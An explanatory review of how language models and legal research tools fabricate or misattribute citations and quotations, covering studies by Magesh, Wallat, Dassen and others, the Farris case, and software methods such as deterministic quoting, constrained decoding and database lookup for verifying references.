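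### Legal research tools

After *Mata*, legal publishers marketed retrieval as the solution to invented cases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, made similar claims. In early 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three of the publishers' retrieval products with 202 questions and checked the answers by hand. They registered the questions publicly beforehand to show that they hadn't picked the ones the products got wrong.

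An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. An answer was incomplete if the tool declined to respond, missed the point, or gave no source for a correct claim. Lexis+ AI answered 65 per cent of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17 per cent. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42 per cent and hallucinated on 33 per cent. GPT-4, given no sources, hallucinated on 43 per cent, according to *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article in the online legal journal LLRX.

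The third product, Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on about 17 per cent of the questions, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60 per cent. At least four in ten of its complete answers therefore contained a hallucination, compared with about two in ten for Lexis+ AI. As with models that decline to answer, a tool's error rate can be low partly because it seldom gives a full answer.

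Retrieval can go wrong at different steps. Sometimes there is nothing to find. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure case that another judge decided. The search presumably matched the name "Luther", and the model used the result instead of answering that no such judge existed.

In other cases the search finds a passage that resembles the question but concerns something else. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which deals with mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a definition of "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Similar wording is a poor guide to relevance in law, where the right authority also depends on the court, the date and whether a later decision has overruled it. Lexis+ AI described an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned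 in 2022, and cited in support a real case that was still valid but discussed the old standard.

A model can also add something that no source contains. Westlaw's tool, for example, described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may follow its training data instead of its sources when the retrieved text gives an exception but the training data mostly state the general rule.

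Much of the dispute with the publishers is about what "hallucination" means. LexisNexis's promise could be true if it meant only that every link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would meet that standard too. Their own definition is closer to what a lawyer needs, but it counts both false statements of law and bad citations as hallucinations, so readers can't tell from the headline rates how many citations failed, or how many of those were to sources that don't exist.

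The questions also included 22 with false premises and 30 on details that language models are known to get wrong, so the rates may not apply to everyday use. The publishers also disputed the results. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that Thomson Reuters cited unpublished internal tests with lower error rates, and that both companies have since released newer products. The study is good evidence that retrieval did not solve the problem in 2024, but it doesn't measure the error rate of the tools lawyers use now.

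### Real cases with invented quotations

*United States v. Farris* (2026), a Sixth Circuit decision in a criminal appeal from Kentucky, involved one of the newer products, Westlaw's CoCounsel. John Farris's lawyer, Steven Howe, had filed briefs prepared with it. According to the judges' findings, reprinted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), every citation in question referred to a real authority, but the quotations were not in the cited sources. One of them, "no evidence [the defendant] directed or supervised anyone else", was presented as an earlier court's reason for vacating a sentence increase.

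The judges also searched elsewhere for the quotations and found no legal authority with the same or similar wording, so they ruled out a simple mix-up between cases. They found that the briefs misrepresented what two other real cases had decided. As LLRX reports, the court held that citing real cases did not excuse Howe, who had left his staff to supervise the AI-generated work.

A lawyer could discover the problem in *Mata* by searching for *Varghese* and not finding it, but every case cited in *Farris* existed, so a reader had to open the cases and look for the quoted words. One would expect this change from a tool with access to a legal database, but the opinion doesn't establish how the quotations arose. CoCounsel may have found the right cases and then composed quotations from memory, or it may have put quotation marks around its own summary. One case also can't show how often this happens.

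Retrieval makes exact quotation possible, but the basic process does not force the model to copy, and a paraphrase is often a likely continuation even when the original text is in the context. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch describe chatbots that attribute quoted text to pages where it does not appear, but they did not measure how often this happens.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

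A citation can be correct even if the model never relied on the document. For example, a model might write from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls such a citation correct but unfaithful. A citation is faithful only if the document supports the claim and influenced what the model wrote.

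Some systems produce unfaithful citations by design, because they write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards. These citations can still be correct. In OpenScholar, the final step of adding missing citations raised GPT-4o's score in computer science from 30.6 to 39.5. But because such a system searches for documents that agree with what it has already written, it may cite one that merely mentions the same words.

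Wallat and colleagues tested whether this also happens in a model that cites as it writes. They used Command-R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents. They gave it 1,444 questions that people had typed into a search engine, with five Wikipedia passages for each. Even this model could add citations after the fact, because it first writes an answer without citations and then a version with them.

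In the experiment, the team asked the model who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. It answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The team then pasted the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of an unrelated passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When they asked the question again with this passage added to the context, the model cited it for the same answer.

They repeated this with three kinds of passage and discarded the cases in which the model's answer had changed.

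| Passage to which they added the words | Times the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random passage from another question | 116 of 936 (12%) |
| Relevant passage that the model had not cited | 273 of 476 (57%) |
| Passage that the model had cited for something else | 290 of 525 (55%) |

The experiment measured how often one model cited an altered passage under the condition that produced the most such citations. It didn't measure what share of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful, so it doesn't support Wallat and colleagues' summary that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness, a figure other papers have repeated. In the *Rocky* example, the model kept its two original citations, so the answer may well have come from those passages.

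The large gap between random and relevant passages also suggests that the model was doing more than matching words. If a passage about *Rocky* ends with "Carl Weathers", a human reader might reasonably take it as a hint about the cast. Wallat and colleagues tried to rule out such hints by giving the model only the altered passages it had cited. It reproduced the original statement 14 to 21 per cent of the time, compared with only 30 to 43 per cent when given the passages it had originally cited. The altered passages were less informative, as intended, but still of some use, and the low rate with the original passages suggests that the model's answers are unstable.

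The result for random passages is the most convincing. A text about Nixon gives no reason to think that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed, but the model cited such passages about one time in eight. It can therefore cite a document because it contains the right words, even if it doesn't support the claim. A more direct test would be to change the relevant fact in a cited document and check whether the answer changes too. The team left this for later work because a model might respond by switching to another document or to its memory, which is hard to observe from outside.

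In one study, Command-R+ never cited a passage number that did not exist. The researchers suggest that a model should label anything it writes from memory as such, instead of finding a document to go with it. A citation added that way is unfaithful, because the model did not take the claim from the document. If the document supports the claim, the citation is still good enough for a reader who only wants to confirm a fact. When the model's memory is wrong, however, the citation makes the error look as if it came from a source.

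### Signs of a wrong citation inside the model

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of unsupported citations in a model's internal activity. Two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote reports from 15 supplied documents and cited one per sentence, in the form "[Source: 1]". A larger Llama model then judged whether each cited document supported the sentence. Its judgements agreed fairly well with those of two people who checked 100 of them.

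The larger of the two models gave 107 unsupported citations out of 572 (19 per cent), and the smaller gave 93 out of 301 (31 per cent). Both models had been given all the documents and only had to cite the right one by number. An unsupported citation can also be a misattribution, since one of the other documents may contain the fact. In one illustration, a report gives the correct dose of a drug, 100 mg, but cites a document that gives 10 mg.

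Dassen and colleagues measured what happens as the model writes the citation number. Each layer changes a token's hidden state in two steps:

new state = old state + attention update + feed-forward update

Attention brings in information from other tokens, including those in the documents. The feed-forward network contains the layer's neurons, and researchers think it stores much of the model's knowledge. The team computed four scores from these two parts.

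| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Context alignment | How similar the citation's hidden state is to those of the document tokens it attends to |
| First-token attention | The share of attention that goes to the first token in the context |
| Parametric force | The length of the feed-forward update |
| Pathway alignment | How far the two updates point in the same direction, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same) |

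Models often attend heavily to the first token, and some researchers think this helps keep information in a long text from blurring together. For pathway alignment, updates of (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction.

In both models, parametric force and first-token attention were higher for correct citations. This goes against an earlier theory that models make errors with retrieved documents because they rely too much on stored knowledge. Perhaps stored knowledge helps a model recognise which document a fact came from. But Dassen and colleagues did not change any of the scores to see whether the citations changed, so they have shown only a correlation.

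Their further claim, that larger models cite differently, has less support. Pathway alignment was higher for correct citations in the 3B model but, in the most successful analysis, lower for them in the 8B model. The comparison involves only two models, and the team used all of the smaller model's components but only the most predictive quarter of the larger model's, which could have produced the difference.

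Combined into a detector, the four scores reached an AUC of 0.715 on the 3B model and 0.737 on the 8B model. The paper's reported improvement of up to 37.5 per cent over the best earlier method of this kind comes from the largest of several comparisons, in which the earlier method scored only 0.536, barely above chance. The improvement over perplexity was modest. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own tokens, reached 0.638 and 0.670 without any training.

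Dassen and colleagues imagine software that would mark doubtful citations with an asterisk. To show why readers need these marks, they put a false citation in their own introduction, crediting Shakespeare's *Sonnets* with a finding about how citations increase trust, and disclosed it on the last page. At the accuracy they report for the 8B model, the software would mark about 220 of the model's 572 citations, including about 74 of the 107 unsupported ones. The other 146 or so marks would be on good citations.

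## Forcing quotations and references to match a real source

A tool with access to a legal database can still invent quotations from real cases, as in *Farris*, and a model with web search can still get a DOI wrong. Software can prevent or catch many of these errors because it can check whether an exact string of words appears in a text. The software can insert the quotation or reference itself, restrict what the model writes, or compare the finished output with a source.

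### Pointing to a passage

The surest way to keep a model from altering a quotation is to have other software insert the text. Yeung (2024) proposed this for healthcare software in *Deterministic Quoting*. The model chooses a passage from the source material, and a database lookup supplies the text. The program displays the inserted text on a blue background so readers can distinguish it from the model's own words. Willison (2024) wrote that the only way to guarantee that a model hasn't changed a text is not to send the text through the model. Both warned that the model may still pick the wrong passage.

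Anthropic has built a similar method into its programming interface. According to the documentation, *Citations*, software first splits each document into sentences. Claude then writes its answer and marks the sentences that support each part, and the software turns the marks into locations and quoted text. For a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", Claude might answer that the grass is green and point to characters 0 to 20, which the software then copies from the document.

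Earlier documentation from Anthropic guarantees "valid pointers to the provided documents". This guarantee covers only the text the software copies. Claude could still misstate a passage in its own sentences or put its own words in quotation marks. The current documentation adds that some statements may have no citation, so developers have to check for missing citations.

*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) compared copying text with pointing to it, using questions about British clinical guidelines. In one condition the model was told to copy the relevant sentences exactly, and in another it was given guidelines with numbered lines and returned only the line numbers. Returning line numbers gave the best results overall, with answers that contained up to 95 per cent of the medical terms in the reference answers. However, the team had made the reference answers for one of the three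 sets of guidelines by selecting lines, which favours a method that returns whole lines.

Ive and colleagues also found that asking for the smallest safe set of sentences made answers more precise but left out relevant material. Omission is a serious risk with this method. A model could quote the line that gives a drug's dose word for word but skip the next one, which halves the dose for patients with kidney disease.

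Pointing also works for references. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, connected Claude Sonnet 4.5 to DBLP, a bibliography of computer science. The model searches DBLP and passes on the key of the record it selects, and software writes that record directly to a file. Szeider tested this on vague descriptions of 104 papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and repeated the test three times.

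| Result | Web search only | DBLP, model writes the entry | DBLP, software writes the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Incomplete | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

With web search alone, the model sometimes replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, such as changing Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad. Searching DBLP removed these errors, but the model often left out the DOI, volume or pages when it wrote the bibliography entry itself.

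The zeros in the last column follow from the design, because the correct answers also came from DBLP. Szeider drew all 104 papers from DBLP, so the test doesn't show what happens when a paper has no record there. About one entry in six was for the wrong paper, mainly because the descriptions were ambiguous. Such an entry may be hard to notice, since all its details agree. In ordinary use, the model could ask which paper the user meant.

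### Restricting what the model can write

A model can also write the quotation itself while software blocks every token that would depart from the source. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes the use of this method in GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights that answered questions from web pages. GopherCite wrote an answer, the title of a page, and a supporting quotation, with special markers around each. After the marker that opened a quotation, the software allowed only tokens that continued a string found in the supplied pages.

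Suppose a page contains the sentence "Winter storms rarely refill the dredged channel." The model has written "Winter storms" and gives "seldom" a 60 per cent probability of coming next and "rarely" 30 per cent. The software removes "seldom" because "Winter storms seldom" doesn't appear on the page, so the model has to write "rarely".

After a short round of fine-tuning, GopherCite quoted its source exactly about 75 per cent of the time even without the restriction. About one quotation in four was inexact, although the source was in the context.

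The restriction guarantees that a quotation's wording matches the source, but not that the quotation is relevant. Menick and colleagues asked people whether answers to questions from a Reddit forum were plausible and whether the quotations supported them. With the restriction on, answers from a model that had only seen examples of the format met both standards 20.7 per cent of the time. When the model wrote just the answer and software picked the most similar passage, the figure was 42.1 per cent. The best version of GopherCite, trained on people's ratings, reached 66.9 per cent. The restriction may even do some harm, because it works one token at a time. Once the opening words fit only one passage, the model has to continue that passage, even if the rest is irrelevant.

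Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, tried to make models quote more from memory, without giving them any documents. Their method, Quote-Tuning, scores an answer by the share of its 25-character strings that occur in Wikipedia. It checks each string with a Bloom filter, a compact index that finds every string stored in it but occasionally reports one that isn't there. The team generated several answers to each question, paired answers of similar length, and trained the model to prefer the one with the higher score.

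Training raised a small Llama 2 chat model's average score from 34.9 to 54.5 per cent on questions that people had typed into Google. It raised the base version's score from 25.7 to 59.2 per cent on continuing Wikipedia passages. In one example, the original model gave LeBron James as the basketball player with the most MVP awards, while the trained model gave the correct answer, Kareem Abdul-Jabbar.

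This is much weaker than a guarantee. Nearly half of the text still matched nothing, and 25 characters is only four or five words, so stock phrases count as quotations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't distinguish many short matches from a few long ones. A model could join fragments of two articles into a false sentence and still score well.

### Comparing a quotation with its source

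Most chatbots don't restrict quotations in this way, so their quotations have to be checked afterwards. Software can find the words between quotation marks, obtain the named source, and search it for those words. It first has to remove harmless differences, such as curly quotation marks, extra spaces and words split at the end of a line. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, the software has to search for each piece separately.

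An exact search then answers yes or no. Approximate matching instead counts edits, the smallest number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits ÷ length of the longer text

Counting edits works better than comparing two texts position by position, because one extra word shifts everything after it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example from the last pages of *The Great Gatsby*. One model's version of a sentence was 2 token edits from the original but differed from it at 22 positions.

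A third option is to give both texts to another language model, the judge, and ask whether they mean the same thing. The table applies all three methods to the sentence about winter storms, which has 48 characters. Approximate matching requires a similarity of 90 per cent, the cut-off that Xu and colleagues used for titles. The last column shows the answer a reliable judge should give.

| Quotation | Exact matching | Approximate matching | Judge of meaning |
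|---|---|---|---|
| "seldom" replaces "rarely" | Rejects | Rejects (87.5%) | Accepts |
| "rapidly" replaces "rarely" | Rejects | Accepts (93.9%) | Rejects |
| Every word is correct, but the source file splits "dredged" with a hyphen and a line break | Rejects | Accepts (96%) | Accepts |

Approximate matching can accept a quotation that reverses the source's meaning and reject one that preserves it. If the source says "rarely", a quotation with "rapidly" may pass while one with "seldom" fails, because "rapidly" is spelled more like "rarely". Approximate matching can also accept a long quotation with a missing "not" or a changed digit. Lowering the cut-off would let more altered quotations through, while raising it would bring back the false alarms caused by messy files.

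Exact matching catches every changed word, including both of the changes above, but it also rejects the genuine quotation unless the software cleans up the text first. The judge catches the reversal but misses "seldom", even though that change also makes the quotation fabricated. The judge could look for differences in wording instead, but an exact search finds them more reliably and with very little computation.

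The three methods are therefore most useful together. Only an exact match, after cleaning, should count as a verified quotation. If there is no exact match, approximate matching can find the nearest passage and show a person how the quotation differs from it. This also distinguishes an altered quotation from one with no counterpart in the source. A judge is better suited to checking whether the passage supports what the writer says about it.

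### Looking up references

Software can check a reference by looking up its DOI or searching for its title. A DOI leads to a single record, but the software still has to compare that record's title and authors with those in the reference, because the DOI on an invented reference often belongs to an unrelated article.

Bienz and colleagues built a title search for their audit of conference papers. Their program extracts the text of a paper, isolates the bibliography, splits it into entries, and picks out the title, authors and venue of each. It searches up to six sources, including arXiv, DBLP, Google Books and Crossref, a registry of DOIs. It accepts only perfect matches. For the rest, it prints the closest record and highlights the differences. A person then searches the web for these entries and, if that fails, looks at the cited pages of the journal or proceedings. The program uses no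 AI, partly because many reviewers are not allowed to use generative AI.

Papers often have 30 to 100 references, or more, and the program leaves about 5 to 10 for a person to check. Many of these are real, such as references to an earlier version of a preprint with a different title, or to work from USENIX, a computing association whose papers the databases list inconsistently.

### The BibTeX study

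Rao and Callison-Burch measured how much a lookup improves references that a model has already written. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to write references for 931 papers in BibTeX, a file format that stores each field separately. The papers covered AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Some were famous, some had few citations, and some dated from 2025 or 2026. Each prompt gave the title and one or two authors. The models searched the web for 97.4 per cent of the entries. The table shows how often each field was correct.

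| Field | All papers | Highly cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of publication | 91.1% | 99.4% | 72.4% |
| Authors | 91.1% | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Year | 88.3% | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Venue | 87.6% | 97.4% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 83.3% | 89.8% | 57.2% |
| Title | 80.6% | 90.6% | 71.6% |
| Pages | 77.5% | 93.2% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 75.5% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Issue number | 72.0% | 74.1% | 59.3% |

Most of the errors were omissions. Of all fields, 10.1 per cent were missing, 3.5 per cent were partly right, 1.8 per cent were invented, and 1.0 per cent belonged to another work. The invented details could be very plausible. For example, Gemini listed a nine-page paper as pages 539 to 547, when the correct pages are 548 to 556.

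The figure for authors comes from a lenient test that checks only the first author's surname. When Rao and Callison-Burch required all the surnames, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points, mostly because of shortened author lists and differences in how names were written. Many of the titles counted as wrong differed only in formatting, so the figure for titles understates accuracy.

Rao and Callison-Burch believe that models often find the right paper and then write its details from memory. This would explain why models did so badly on recent papers, but they concede that the companies' search tools don't show whether a model copied a detail or recalled it.

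One remedy is clibib, a short program that takes a DOI or another identifier and fetches the matching record from Crossref and other databases. Researchers tested it in two ways. In the first, the model searched the web for an identifier, ran clibib itself, and wrote the bibliography entry. Google's interface did not allow this method. In the second, the model wrote an entry first. Software then ran clibib, gave the model both versions, and told it to prefer the database's details if the titles matched.

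| Fields correct | No lookup | Model runs the lookup | Software runs the lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | not tested | 94.9% |

With the second method, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9 to 78.3 per cent. Issue numbers improved most, by 22 percentage points, followed by DOIs (15) and pages (13). The model introduced errors into 0.8 per cent of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8 per cent under the first method.

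Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that separating searching from revising helps. That may be true, but the methods they compared also differed in how papers were looked up. In the published procedure, the software looked up each paper by the web address or DOI in the test's own records, whereas under the first method the model had to find an identifier from the title and authors. People who ask a chatbot for a reference usually have no identifier either, so 78.3 per cent is probably too optimistic for everyday use.

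The correct answers also came partly from the server that clibib queries, which could inflate the gains. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the analysis without materials science, the one subject they had not compared with a second database, and found a slightly larger gain. This is partly reassuring, but the second databases had matched only about half of the papers in the other three subjects.

After the second method, more than a fifth of the entries still contained an error. Some papers had no database record. In the test of the first method, 11 per cent of lookups found nothing, rising to 18 per cent in AI, where many workshop papers and preprints are missing from the databases. In other cases the model left out details. Entries for the wrong paper also mostly went uncorrected, and clibib fully corrected only 2 of the 14 clearest examples. This was likely to happen because the model was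 instructed to keep its own entry if the title differed from the one in the retrieved record.

In the same study, fixed rules settled 93.6 per cent of the fields, and a judge model classified the remaining errors. A person who relabelled 521 of these errors agreed with the judge on 80.4 per cent. The judge often treated the DOI of a paper's preprint as belonging to a different paper. Using such a judge to decide which references to delete would therefore remove some real ones.

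### Genuine words and missing records

A quotation can match its source exactly and still be untrue or unfairly used. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and accurately quoted a page about the company's slogan. On questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, people found 59.3 per cent of its answers plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.2 per cent both true and informative. Menick and colleagues also warn that a model can quote one study and ignore several that failed to replicate it. In law, a genuine quotation may come from a dissent, or from a passage where the judge describes an argument before rejecting it.

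A failed match also doesn't prove that a quotation or reference is fabricated. Rosenbaum, for example, wrongly attributed a remark from the radio to Meredith Broussard's book, and a search of the book alone would make the quotation look fabricated. Obscure and recent works are the most likely to be missing from databases, and models also get references to them wrong most often. Software can't distinguish an invented reference from a real one that the database lacks, so a person has to look further before calling a reference invented.

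A catalogue record is enough to check a reference, but checking a quotation requires the full text, which may be behind a paywall, in a copyrighted book or in a subscription database. Even a copy of the document may not be enough if it contains no searchable text. For example, Anthropic's feature can't cite a PDF of scanned images.
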